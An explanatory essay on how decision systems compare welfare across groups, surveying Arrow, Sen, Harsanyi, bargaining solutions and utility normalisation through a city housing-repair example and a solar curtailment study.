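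Health-state values usually run from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health. If someone finds eight healthy years as good as ten with severe asthma, she values living with severe asthma at 0.8. People who have asthma may answer differently from people who only imagine it. It is a factual question which group understands the condition better, but deciding whether taxpayers should have a say because they pay for treatment requires a value judgement. Setting full health at 1 for everyone also assumes that a healthy year is worth the same to each person.

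The relative cost of two errors is the clearest failure in the table, even though it often appears in software as just another setting. Let p be the probability that a ceiling is dangerous, and let missing a dangerous ceiling be c times as bad as inspecting a safe one. Inspection is then the better choice when p·c is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + c).

If c is 4, the city should inspect whenever the probability p is above 20 per cent, and if c is 9, whenever it is above 10 per cent. The surveyor can use her expertise to estimate p but not to choose c, because choosing c means weighing a family's injuries against an inspector's wasted morning.

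Hertweck and colleagues explicitly treat such decisions as value judgements. Their framework requires the people involved to specify one measure of benefit or harm for the decision maker and another for the people the decisions affect. Observing an organisation's behaviour is usually not enough to determine its measure, because it may pursue several goals, and combining them into one measure requires a normative assumption. The framework counts only what people gain or lose through the decisions, not how well off they are overall. A city that adopted it could compare the two groups' gains from a programme, but the comparison would not show which group was worse off to begin with.

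### Mixed claims

Researchers can partly test the claim that programme Y raises tenants' well-being more than programme X does, but they must first decide what well-being is. Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls such claims mixed. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential (concerning what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgment. A claim about the probability that a ceiling will fall isn't mixed, because defining "fall" doesn't require a value judgment, even though values determine how high that probability must be before the city inspects.

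Psychologists have used three main conceptions of well-being: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and meaning. The choice among them limits what a researcher can find. A researcher who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can't find that a constant complainer is living well, and one who measures only emotions can't find that a tortured artist is, even if she eagerly endorses her own life. Alexandrova cites Kahneman and Deaton's 2010 finding that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Two careful people could therefore accept all of the data and still disagree about whether economic growth makes people better off.

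The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep value judgments out of science by separating appraisal, which endorses an ideal, from estimation, which only measures how far something meets it. A designer could follow him by writing "if well-being is life satisfaction, Y raises it more than X does". This counts as estimation because people can check it without accepting that well-being is life satisfaction. Alexandrova objects that researchers must still choose which conceptions of well-being to study. They can't adopt the community's conception, because its members disagree, and they can't study every conception, because some traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God or a meditative state.

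She also rejects leaving the choice to philosophers or voters alone, because value judgments recur throughout the research and researchers learn about values by learning facts. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to children's well-being because they know how institutions harmed orphans. This is a good reason to include researchers in the discussion, but Nagel's conditional claims remain useful. If Y comes out ahead under every conception of welfare that the tenants take seriously, the city doesn't need to choose between those conceptions.

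Alexandrova relies on this kind of agreement herself. She wants to prevent two mistakes, which she calls imposition and inattention. Imposition is building in a view of well-being that the people under study have good reason to reject. Inattention is failing to notice that one has made a value judgment, as when a Treasury economist told a British civil servant that cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means. She asks researchers to state the values in their measures and then check whether their finding holds under rival conceptions of well-being. If it doesn't, she wants them to settle the choice by deliberating with scholars of well-being, the officials who will use the measure and a sample of the people it will affect. Her nearest example is the British statistics office, which consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 and settled on a measure that includes happiness and life satisfaction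 as well as life expectancy and education. She admits that the deliberations she proposes are expensive and may not work.

Claims that pass this process have what Alexandrova calls procedural objectivity, which gives a community reason to trust the values in them. They are still judgement-based information in the sense used here, because a careful person with other values might choose another measure. Agreement between measures also doesn't determine k. Programme Y might do better on sleep, illness and life satisfaction, but if all three calculations count a point on group B's scale as equal to a point on group A's, comparing their results can't test that assumption.

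### Choosing a theory and choosing a measure

After a city agrees on what welfare is, it still has to measure it. Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, studies welfarism, the view that social welfare depends only on how well off individuals are. She separates the ethical choice of a theory of well-being from the technical choice of what to measure in practice. She argues that measurement often doesn't apply the theory faithfully and that values can enter there too, although many people assume they enter only with the theory.

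Jeremy Bentham, for example, defined utility as pleasures and pains, but information about them is expensive to collect and easy to manipulate. He therefore advised officials to use the amounts people would pay, adjusted for circumstances that anyone can observe. Hausman and Michael McPherson similarly treat preferences as evidence of welfare, not as welfare itself, and only when people are choosing in their own interest and are reasonably good judges of it. Baujard points out that checking these conditions raises ethical questions again.

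Suppose the city decides that welfare is health and measures it by complaints about repairs. Group A's tenants complain online, while many in group B are too afraid of their landlord to complain. A programme could then reduce complaints and leave more people ill. Baujard uses the term "tension claim" for the possibility that a policy raises welfare according to the measure and lowers it according to the theory. The city can detect this problem if it has medical records, which people with different moral views would read in the same way. With those records, it can test objectively whether complaints are a good proxy for health, but not whether health is the right theory of welfare. If the city had chosen a theory under which welfare is hard to observe directly, it would have no such records to compare with the complaints.

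Data on choices can also mislead when the survey didn't offer the options that the city is considering. In Baujard's example, 56 per cent of people prefer cars to buses and 52 per cent prefer taxis to the metro. These figures don't establish that most people prefer cars and taxis together to buses and the metro, because nobody asked about the combinations. In a model that assumes preferences are uniformly distributed, Baujard calculates only a 4.55 per cent probability that a majority has this preference. That probability depends on the model's assumption, but the data lack information about the combinations whatever the model assumes. Asking tenants about roofs and windows separately leaves the same gap if the city plans to repair both.

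### Size and importance in one number

The separation is hardest to maintain at the point where the system adds up the groups' utilities. Let group A's moral weight be 1 and group B's be w, with k as the exchange rate. An option x is then worth

V(x) = u_A(x) + w·k·u_B(x).

Programme X is worth 10 + 2wk and Y is worth 4 + 6wk, so Y is worth more when wk is above 1.5, the same threshold that Hammond's decision-maker faced. A city that believes k is 3 and weights the groups equally gets totals of 16 for X and 22 for Y, and so does a city that believes k is 1 and gives B triple weight.

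The two cities will also agree about every other option, including every lottery. The formula uses only the product of w and k, so multiplying k by any positive number and dividing w by the same number changes none of the values. "B's gain is larger" and "B's gain counts for more" therefore lead to the same choices, although the first is about the tenants' welfare and the second is about the city's priorities.

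Harsanyi's best-known argument for adding utilities doesn't remove the difficulty of comparing welfare between people. He proved in 1955 that if each person's preferences and society's preferences all fit expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then a weighted sum of individual utilities represents society's ranking. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the sum works only for a suitable choice of each person's utility function. If the designer triples B's function, she must cut B's weight to a third to keep the same ranking, and the theorem doesn't determine which version shows the true size of B's gains.

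The philosopher John Broome thinks that objective information about welfare may not be separate from judgement. On his view, when people judge that one benefit counts for more than another, their judgement also determines that it is the greater benefit. Nebel, who quotes Broome's argument, disagrees and prefers an independent way of comparing welfare. The case of a city that repairs B's buildings first to make up for years of neglect seems to support Nebel, since the city can say that B's tenants gain less but are owed the repairs. A defender of Broome could reply that neglect itself harms B's tenants, so they benefit more from redress than it appears. But the city would then need some idea of how large that harm is before deciding what to do about it.

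### When choices can separate them

Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that the plain weighted sum is an exception. Suppose that the city is uncertain how much weight each group should have. It considers a set Λ of possible weightings, each of which adds up to 1, and values an option by the weighting that gives it the lowest total:

V(x) = min over λ in Λ of Σ λᵢuᵢ(x).

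If each group's weight can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, giving 2/3 to the worse-off group always produces the lowest total. If k is 3, the city will give up as many as 6 of A's units for one of B's while B is worse off, but no more than 1.5 once A is worse off.

An observer who doesn't know k can look for the points where this rate changes. She might find that it changes when A has 3 units and B has 1, and when A has 6 and B has 2. If the groups are equally well off at these points, three of A's units match one of B's, so k is 3. She can then work out from the rates of 6 and 1.5 that B's weight ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Under a plain weighted sum the rate is the same everywhere, so she can't find k this way.

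Mononen proves that this works for all rules of this form. An observer can identify the weights, and the utilities up to a common rescaling, exactly when the set of weightings has a non-empty interior. For two groups, this means a range of weights instead of a single value. An equivalent condition is that any redistribution that helps one person and harms another changes social welfare in some situation. A small departure from the plain sum is enough. For example, if a rule combines everyone's average utility with the utility of the worst-off person, the observer can identify both the weights and the utilities as long as the worst-off person's utility gets some extra weight. Although the plain sum is a mathematical exception, it is not rare in practice.

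The method requires a lot of information, because the observer needs to know how every tenant and the city rank lotteries. The lotteries must also be varied enough to change one person's utility without changing anyone else's. Each tenant must follow expected utility theory, but the city must depart from it when people's interests conflict. Mononen illustrates the departure with a case from the economist Peter Diamond. One option gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, and another does the reverse. A city that follows expected utility theory and treats the two people alike is indifferent between either option and a coin toss between them. The cautious city prefers the toss because it gives both people an expected utility of ½. Whether the method extends to other kinds of rules, or to people who don't follow expected utility theory, is an open question.

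The observer learns how the city compares the tenants. Two careful people who studied its rankings could both record that the city treats one of B's units as equal to three of A's. This would be objective information about the city, but it wouldn't show that the city is right about the tenants.

The inference also assumes that the rate changes where the groups are equally well off. Suppose k is really 1, and the city counts both groups' gains equally unless B has less than half of A's welfare, in which case it counts B's gains four times as much. The rate then changes where A has twice B's welfare, such as when A has 2 units and B has 1, or A has 4 and B has 2. Mononen's formula can't represent this policy using the tenants' true utilities, because the weights would not always add up to 1. The formula fits exactly if B's utilities are doubled, so the observer would conclude that k is 2 and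 mistake the city's policy of helping B once B falls far behind for a belief about the size of B's gains.

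## What each comparability assumption lets a decision rule do

A designer has to decide in advance which comparisons between tenants to allow, rather than infer from a city's choices how it compares them. That decision limits the rules she can use, in ways Amartya Sen worked out in 1970. In his framework, a profile is a list of utility functions, one for each person, and a rule turns every possible profile into a ranking of the options. In the city's profile, programmes X, Y and Z give group A utilities of 10, 4 and 0, and group B utilities of 2, 6 and 0.

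A comparability assumption states which comparisons between people's utility numbers are meaningful. Sen turned each assumption into a test. He listed the rescalings of utility that preserve every meaningful comparison, and required a decision rule's ranking to stay the same under all of them. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) sets out the main cases. In the table, uᵢ is person i's utility, multipliers are positive, and φ is any function that gives higher numbers to higher utilities.

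| Meaningful comparisons between people | uᵢ may become | A change the ranking must survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Triple B's numbers |
| Gains and losses (units) | a·uᵢ + bᵢ | Add 10 to B's numbers |
| Levels | φ(uᵢ) | Lower every 10 to 7 and leave the rest |
| Levels and units | a·uᵢ + b | Double everyone's numbers |

Weaker assumptions, such as a range for k, fall between these cases. A rule can use less information when its ranking must stay the same under more rescalings.

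Tripling B's numbers changes the option with the higher utilitarian sum from X to Y, while adding 10 to each of them does not affect which option is higher. Lowering every 10 to 7 keeps all the numbers in the same order, but X's total falls from 12 to 9 while Y's stays at 10. Ranking options by their sums therefore requires comparing gains and losses between people, and comparing levels alone is not enough.

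Maximin ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off. It picks Y over X because the worst-off group has 4 under Y and 2 under X. Lowering every 10 to 7 doesn't change this. But if the designer adds 10 to B's numbers, group A is worst off under both programmes, with 10 under X and 4 under Y, so maximin picks X.

The exchange rate k can also lead the two rules to opposite choices. If k is 3 and the zeros on the two scales match, B has 6 under X and 18 under Y on A's scale. The sum rule now picks Y, by 22 to 16, while maximin picks X, which leaves nobody below 6. A larger k increases both B's gain from Y and B's welfare under X, as measured on A's scale.

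### Arrow's theorem and cardinal utility

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy four conditions if it uses only each person's ordering of the options. The rule must produce a ranking for every possible profile, and it must rank one option above another if everyone is better off with the first. Its ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule also must not have a dictator, a person whose ordering always determines the ranking.

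Cardinal utilities show how strongly each group prefers one programme to another, but Sen proved that they make no difference if every person's scale can still have its own multiplier and constant. When the rule ranks two programmes, independence limits it to two numbers per group, and a suitable multiplier and constant can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying A's 10 and 4 by 1/6 and adding 98⅓ gives 100 and 99. The strength of A's preference for X over Y can be measured only by comparison with another option, such as Z, which independence excludes.

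The argument is short for two groups if the rule depends only on utilities, not on the options' names. Group A has utility 10 under option X and 4 under Y, while group B has 2 and 6. Rescaling each group's utilities separately can turn these numbers into those of any other conflict between the groups, so the rule must favour the same group in every conflict. That makes A a dictator if the rule picks X here, or B if it picks Y.

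The rule can't treat every conflict as a tie either. An option W that gives A 11 and B 3 would tie with Y, and X would also tie with Y, so W and X would be equally good. But both groups are better off with W than with X.

A slightly stronger condition, Strong Pareto, requires an option to rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Nebel (2023) notes in *Ethics without numbers* that this leaves only rules that are chains of dictators. For example, group A might always get the programme it prefers, with B deciding only when A is indifferent.

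### Comparing gains and losses

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that comparing gains and losses between people lets a decision rule rank options by the utilitarian sum. They also showed that a rule must use this sum if it considers only utilities, satisfies Strong Pareto and anonymity, and keeps the same ranking when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number and a separate constant is added for each person. Anonymity means that an option remains equally good if people swap utilities.

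In the city example, separate constants allow the designer to subtract 4 from all of A's utilities and 2 from all of B's. X then gives A 6 and B 0, and Y gives A 0 and B 4. By anonymity, Y is exactly as good as an outcome that gives A 4 and B 0. X gives A more than that outcome does and B the same, so X must rank above Y.

The theorem assumes a common unit but doesn't provide one, so someone must still choose k.

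The use of anonymity is also questionable, because swapping the groups' utilities treats a 4 for A as the same level of welfare as a 4 for B, and the designer has assumed only that gains and losses are comparable. Nebel argues that the theorem instead needs the principle that the ranking depends only on the sizes of the gains and losses, not on who has them. He proves that this principle and Strong Pareto lead to the sum without any test of rescaling. But the principle is close to the claim that equal gains count equally, so anyone who doubted the sum would doubt the principle too.

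### Comparing levels

Maximin satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions once levels are comparable, but it can ignore most of the people affected. Suppose a third group has a utility of 1 under both programmes. That group is the worst off either way, so maximin ranks X and Y equally, whatever they do for A and B. When the worst-off groups tie, leximin compares the next-worst-off groups. Their utility is 2 under X and 4 under Y, so leximin ranks Y above X.

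Leximin satisfies separability: people whose welfare is the same under two options don't affect how those options rank. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if a rule satisfies Strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and its ranking stays the same whenever one increasing transformation is applied to everyone's welfare, it must be either leximin or leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best off. Comparing welfare levels therefore doesn't commit a city to helping its worst-off tenants, and the city has to add that judgment itself.

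Either way, the priority is extreme, because the rule's inputs don't include the sizes of gains, which could limit the priority. If X gave group A a utility of 10,000 instead of 10, leximin would still pick Y to raise the lowest utility from 2 to 4.

### Comparing both

A designer who can compare both levels and gains can give some priority to the worst off without making it absolute. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, use a result from 1980 by Kevin Roberts to describe the rules available. The rules must satisfy Arrow's conditions on unanimity and independence, and they must be continuous, which means that tiny changes in utility never reverse a strict ranking. They then take the form

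W = ū + g(u₁ − ū, …, uₙ − ū),

where ū is the average utility and g is a function that doubles when all its inputs double. The first term is utilitarian, and the second adjusts for inequality.

One simple rule of this kind gives a share γ of the weight to the lowest utility and the rest to the average. The averages are 6 for X and 5 for Y, and the lowest utilities are 2 and 4. X scores 6 − 4γ and Y scores 5 − γ, so Y ranks first when γ is above one-third. The additional comparisons don't determine γ, so the designer must justify how much priority to give the lowest utility as well as an exchange rate. She could avoid choosing γ by also requiring separability and anonymity. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that ranking by the sum of utilities is the only rule that meets these conditions together with continuity and Strong Pareto.

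These choices can even determine whether an AI system counts as aligned. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, propose an AI policymaker that would set such things as tax rates and public spending. They call it aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare, with future welfare discounted. They measure social welfare by a power mean,

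W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^q)^(1/q),

and explain that the form of the measure depends mostly on which comparisons are meaningful. When q is 1, the formula gives the average, which favours X by 6 to 5. When q approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which favours Y by about 4.9 to 4.5, and at minus infinity it becomes maximin, which also favours Y. A policymaker that chose X would be aligned by one of these measures and misaligned by the others, even if everyone agreed about what the programmes would do.

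### Harsanyi's weights

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem seems to derive a sum without comparing anyone. Besides expected utility theory, the version that Mongin (1994) states requires only that a social planner be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The planner's utility function is then

u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b.

If the planner must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight aᵢ is positive.

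This doesn't contradict Arrow and Sen, because Harsanyi's theorem concerns one set of preferences at a time, so its weights can change whenever someone rescales the utilities. Arrow and Sen were looking for a single rule that turns any profile into a ranking, and such a rule can't adjust its weights unless there is a way to tell that someone has tripled the numbers.

The weights come from the planner's own ranking. Suppose the city's officials satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and judge getting X for certain to be exactly as good as an even chance of Y or Z. Let A's weight be 1 and B's be a. X is then worth 10 + 2a, Y is worth 4 + 6a and Z is worth 0. For the officials' ranking to hold, 10 + 2a must be half of 4 + 6a, so a is 8. Other officials could satisfy the same conditions and give B a weight of 1. The 8 describes how the first officials rank the programmes, so they would be reasoning in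 a circle if they cited it as evidence that B's tenants gain more.

Greaves likewise concludes that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being. The plain sum requires another standard for comparing people.

In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Nebel argues that Harsanyi's theorem needs no comparisons of well-being between people. He rejects both sides of a debate among philosophers about whether the theorem's premises contain hidden comparisons or lead to them as a surprising conclusion. In *Ethics without numbers*, he describes a rule that fits his interpretation. It selects a reference gain for each person, expresses that person's other gains and losses as multiples of it, and adds up the multiples.

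Suppose group A's reference gain is 2 units on A's scale, and A loses three reference gains in moving from X to Y. If B's reference gain is 1 unit on B's scale, B gains four reference gains and the rule selects Y. If it is 2 units, B gains only two and the rule selects X. Each ratio compares a group's gain only with another gain of the same group, so the rule does not assume that either group's gain is larger than the other's. But someone still has to choose the reference gains, and that choice determines which programme is selected, just as the choice of k did.

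### Acting only when nobody loses

A system could avoid comparing people by making only Pareto improvements, changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. In the city, both X and Y are Pareto improvements on Z, so the system would recommend repairing something.

Some popular measures of fairness violate this constraint. Matt and colleagues give an example in which two people have utilities of 2 and 1 under one option and 1 each under another. A system that minimised the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would choose the equal option, even though it leaves one person worse off and the other no better off.

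But the city's dispute is about X and Y, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. A system that acts only when nobody loses will keep whichever one the city has already signed a contract for, regardless of k. A tenant can reasonably ask why the existing contract should decide the dispute.

### One tenant, one vote

Voting produces an answer that rescaling utilities can't change. If the groups are the same size and everyone votes for the programme they prefer, X and Y tie. With one extra household in group A, X wins. The result is the same whether B's tenants stand to lose a coat of paint or a safe ceiling, because votes don't show how much each person stands to gain or lose.

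The Borda count uses more of each voter's ordering by giving an option one point for every option ranked below it. It always ranks options in the same order as Coakley's rule. It avoids Arrow's impossibility by giving up independence, so adding a cheaper version of X could break the tie between X and Y.

Baccelli argues that the Borda count still compares people, though not their welfare. It treats a step in one person's ranking as equal to a step in another's. He concludes that any rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or other information about them. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had called a claim like this "not very profound", since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli responds that choosing a dictator compares only names. If a designer assures the tenants that a rule compares nobody's welfare, they can use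 his argument to ask what the rule treats as equal.

A defender of voting can reply that equal say is a principle about who is entitled to decide, not a claim about welfare. A tenant can vote for X without believing that her group gains more than the other loses, and evidence that B's tenants have more at stake doesn't show that anyone miscounted the votes. Drawing one tenant's name at random and letting her decide would also give everyone an equal say.

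This is a good reply, but it lets the city claim only that the tenants chose X, not that X does them the most good. The city also has to decide who gets a vote, and if it excludes people in other districts because they have little at stake, it is still comparing how much people have at stake.

The reply also depends on people actually voting. Suppose an AI system predicts each tenant's preference from past complaints and applies majority rule to the predictions. The calculation is the same as in an election, but nobody has exercised any authority, so the designer needs some other reason for counting every predicted preference equally.

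### Bargaining from a fallback

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution takes account of how much each person gains, but it doesn't need an exchange rate between their welfare. Each party has a fallback, which is the outcome it gets if the parties fail to agree. The solution is the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks.

With Z as the fallback, X has a product of 10 × 2 = 20 and Y has a product of 4 × 6 = 24, so the Nash rule picks Y. Multiplying B's utilities by k changes the products to 20k and 24k, so the rule still picks Y. Adding 10 to all of B's utilities also has no effect, because B's fallback rises by the same amount.

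Suppose instead that without an agreement B's landlord would evict the tenants, an outcome worth −10 on B's scale. A's fallback is still 0. B now gains 12 from X and 16 from Y, so the products are 120 for X and 64 for Y, and the rule picks X even though both groups value the programmes exactly as before.

The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from X to Y cuts A's gain from 10 to 4, a factor of 0.4. With the original fallback, the move triples B's gain, and 0.4 × 3 is 1.2, so the product rises. With the threat of eviction, the move increases B's gain by only a third, so the product falls. Under this rule, doubling one group's gain exactly makes up for halving the other's, which is also a way of comparing the groups.

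Someone therefore has to justify the choice of fallback rather than the choice of k. The threat of eviction might well lead B's tenants to accept X in a real negotiation, but that doesn't make X the fair choice, since the reason B loses its preferred programme is that its alternative is so bad.

Baccelli explains that a fixed zero also gives another way to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. If all utilities are positive and only their multipliers can differ between people, some rules that multiply utilities satisfy all of Arrow's remaining conditions, including independence. To use one of these rules, the designer would need to set a zero for each group independently of the available options, and the tenants' choices between lotteries don't provide one.

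### Sharing out cuts in solar power

Matt and colleagues, who are engineers, state their comparability assumption openly. When many households generate solar power at once, the local grid may be unable to carry it all, so the operator has to order some of them to generate less, which is called curtailment. Maximising total output would treat a kilowatt as equally valuable to every household, which Matt and colleagues consider hard to justify without detailed evidence about each one. They therefore assume that utilities are cardinal but not comparable between households.

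Sen's theorem forces them to give something up, and they choose independence. For each household, the operator sets a fallback and a best case, which is what the household could claim if it didn't have to share the grid. The rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, then maximises the smallest value of

(uᵢ − fallbackᵢ) / (best caseᵢ − fallbackᵢ).

Rescaling a household's utilities does not change its proportional progress from its fallback to its best case. The researchers prefer this rule to Nash's because, under Nash's rule, a grid expansion meant to benefit a household can leave it with a smaller allowance, which would discourage investment.

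They also show that four existing curtailment schemes are versions of this rule that measure utility by power generated but use different reference points. To see how much the reference points matter, suppose house 1 can generate 8 kilowatts and is using none, while house 2 can generate 4 and is using 2. The grid allows them to generate 6 in total.

| Fallback | Best case | What the rule equalises | House 1 generates | House 2 generates |
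|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full output | Share of full output | 4 kW | 2 kW |
| Own consumption | Full output | Share of possible exports | 3.2 kW | 2.8 kW |
| Own consumption | Own consumption plus a fixed export allowance | Amount exported | 2 kW | 4 kW |
| Full output minus a fixed cut | Full output | Amount cut | 5 kW | 1 kW |

House 1 gets between 2 and 5 kilowatts depending on the scheme, although none of the schemes relies on a judgment about which house benefits more from a kilowatt. Under the last scheme, house 2 has to draw power from the grid while its own panels run below capacity. The researchers point out that using a household's own consumption as the fallback recognises its right to use the power it generates. They describe the reference points as normative choices and want grid operators to be able to explain and defend them.

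They also simulated a day in a model of a neighbourhood in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt. Minimising the total cut treated households very unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids this without estimating what power is worth to anyone. But it treats two households as equals when each is, say, 60 per cent of the way to its best case, even if the missing 40 per cent would heat a swimming pool in one and run a medical device in the other.

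### Whether rescaling tests capture comparability

All of these theorems use the effect of rescaling as a stand-in for the meaning of a comparison, and Nebel doubts that it is a good one. Doubling everyone's numbers could mean that the designer has halved the unit of measurement, or that everyone is twice as well off. The first change shouldn't affect the ranking, but the second might. Sen noticed in 1977 that his framework can't distinguish them.

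Nebel therefore replaces the numbers with the levels of welfare they represent. A designer can then say directly which levels or gains are comparable, and any rescaling is a real change in people's lives. This allows rules that the tests exclude. For example, a city might maximise the number of tenants above some decent minimum and use leximin to break ties. To apply this rule, the city only needs to know who is above the minimum and who is worse off than whom. But the rule fails the test for level comparisons, because lowering everyone's welfare can push some tenants below the minimum and change which programme ranks first.

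Nebel compares this to a collector who keeps only rocks above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another. The collector can use a cut-off while still treating the scale only as a ranking.

Another rule gives more weight to people the worse off they are. It divides each person's welfare v by a fixed amount of welfare λ and adds up the values of −e^(−v/λ). Suppose two tenants could each have exactly λ, or one could have half of λ and the other twice λ. The totals are about −0.736 and −0.742, so the equal option is better under this rule. If everyone's welfare were half as much, the totals would be about −1.213 and −1.147, and the unequal option would be better. The rule fails a test that disallows this reversal, but Nebel does not consider the reversal meaningless, because the tenants really would be worse off.

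He also describes a rule without a dictator that uses only each person's own ordering. It assigns everyone a special level and counts how many people are above theirs under each option. If the counts tie, one person's ordering decides. Nobody has to claim that one person's special level is as good as another's. Arrow's theorem excludes this rule only if the designer adds the rescaling test as a separate requirement.

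There are still reasons to value the tests. If two profiles differ only by a rescaling that preserves every comparison, people may be unable to tell which is correct. A rule that ranks options differently under each would then depend on something undetectable. Nebel doesn't find this decisive, because the right ranking might not be fully knowable. But he grants that, other things being equal, a theory that passes the tests is preferable because it doesn't need special levels and amounts of welfare.

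His example of a bad rule shows why the tests remain useful. The rule picks an arbitrary utility function for each person, treats the resulting numbers as morally significant and adds them up. He likens this to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches. A city that added 10, 4 and 0 to 2, 6 and 0 merely because those numbers were in its database would be doing much the same. Tripling B's numbers exposes the problem, and the designer then has to justify the numbers she added. She might cite evidence for a common unit, or name a special level or amount and defend it to the tenants.

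## Ways of fixing a common unit, and the judgment in each

A designer who adds the two groups' utilities needs to justify the unit she uses. Economists and philosophers have proposed several procedures for choosing a unit, and each assumes something about what is equal between people. The city's example shows how much the answer depends on that assumption.

### From worst to best

Range normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The designer divides group A's numbers by 10 and group B's by 6. Programme X then scores 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 and Y scores 0.40 + 1 = 1.40, so the city picks Y. One of B's original units now counts for 10/6 as much as one of A's, so k is about 1.67.

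Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, named the rule of adding up these rescaled utilities. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, show that the rule treats the whole distance from a person's worst option to their best as the same for everyone. Suppose a planner can shift one percentage point of probability from A's worst option to A's best without affecting B. They ask how many points she would have to shift from B's best option to B's worst to be indifferent between making both changes and making neither. A planner who follows the relative utilitarian rule always answers one.

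Börgers and Choo derive this answer from three conditions on the planner's choices. First, her rate of exchange between two people depends only on those two people's preferences, so she can't protect a minority by giving unusual preferences extra weight. Second, the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. Third, she treats people symmetrically. Börgers and Choo say they are describing how such a planner compares people, not how she should. Their proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover the city's two groups and three programmes.

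Suppose the city adds option W, which rebuilds group B's worst block and does nothing for group A, giving utilities of 0 for A and 11 for B. B's range grows from 6 to 11, and k falls to 10/11, or 0.91. X scores 1.18, W scores 1.00 and Y scores 0.95, so the city picks X, even though nobody's view of X or Y has changed. A tenant in group A who wanted X could get it by proposing a lavish plan for group B.

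Dhillon and Mertens accept that other options can affect the ranking of X and Y. They open with a passage arguing that comparisons based on people's preferences must violate Arrow's independence condition, because only other options can reveal how strongly someone prefers X to Y. They weaken Arrow's conditions, and describe the main change as letting society's ranking respond to the intensity of preferences. The need to measure intensity is a good reason to consult some third option, but not to consult whichever options happen to be on the city's list. Hausman's version uses the best and worst outcomes a person can conceive of, which avoids relying on the list but makes k depend on what the tenants can imagine.

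### Equal spread and equal say

Another way to normalise is to give everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the programmes are equally likely, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 4.11 for group A and 2.49 for group B, so k is 1.65 and Y wins. With W on the list, the standard deviations are 4.09 and 4.21, so k is 0.97 and X wins.

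Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss six rules of this kind in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The table shows them applied to the city.

| What the rule makes equal for everyone | k without W | k with W |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst option to best (range) | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| Variance | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| Average distance from the median option | 1.67 | 0.93 |
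| Average gap between two options | 1.67 | 0.92 |
| Distance from worst option to the mean | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Distance from the mean to the best option | 1.60 | 1.04 |

Every rule picks Y without W and X with it. In this case the list of options matters more than the choice of rule.

Amartya Sen mentioned a version of the fifth rule in 1970 to show that scaling from 0 to 1 is not uniquely fair, since other rules are just as symmetrical. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some rules are better than others at giving everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and must weigh the theories against each other, a problem they consider formally analogous to comparing welfare between people.

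Their main objection to range normalisation is that it ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Similarly, a tenant who cares only about keeping her parking space would get too much weight against a neighbour whose scale runs from a collapsed building to a new one. Equalising the variance instead reduces this advantage.

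They also give a geometric argument for variance. Each utility function is a point in a space with one axis per option, and the function of a person who doesn't care which option wins lies on the diagonal, where all the numbers are equal. The further a function is from the diagonal, the more it can influence the result. Requiring equal straight-line distance from the diagonal gives every function the same variance. But they admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, and other measures lead to range normalisation or to the third rule in the table.

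Another argument comes from voting. A tiny increase in someone's weight would improve the expected result in her own judgment, and variance normalisation is the only rule that makes this improvement equal for everyone. If we count only the chance of changing the result, and not how much the change matters to her, the argument supports the fourth rule instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

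Even if equal say is fair, it may not show how large anyone's gains are. The same authors distinguish three aims that a normalisation could have. It might state how people's utilities really compare. It might deliberately depart from the true comparison, for example to stop someone with extremely strong preferences from dominating every decision. Or it might provide a basis for agreement where there is no true comparison. They don't choose between these aims. If a city limits one tenant's influence for the sake of fairness, that doesn't show she cares less than she seems to, and k would then include part of her moral weight.

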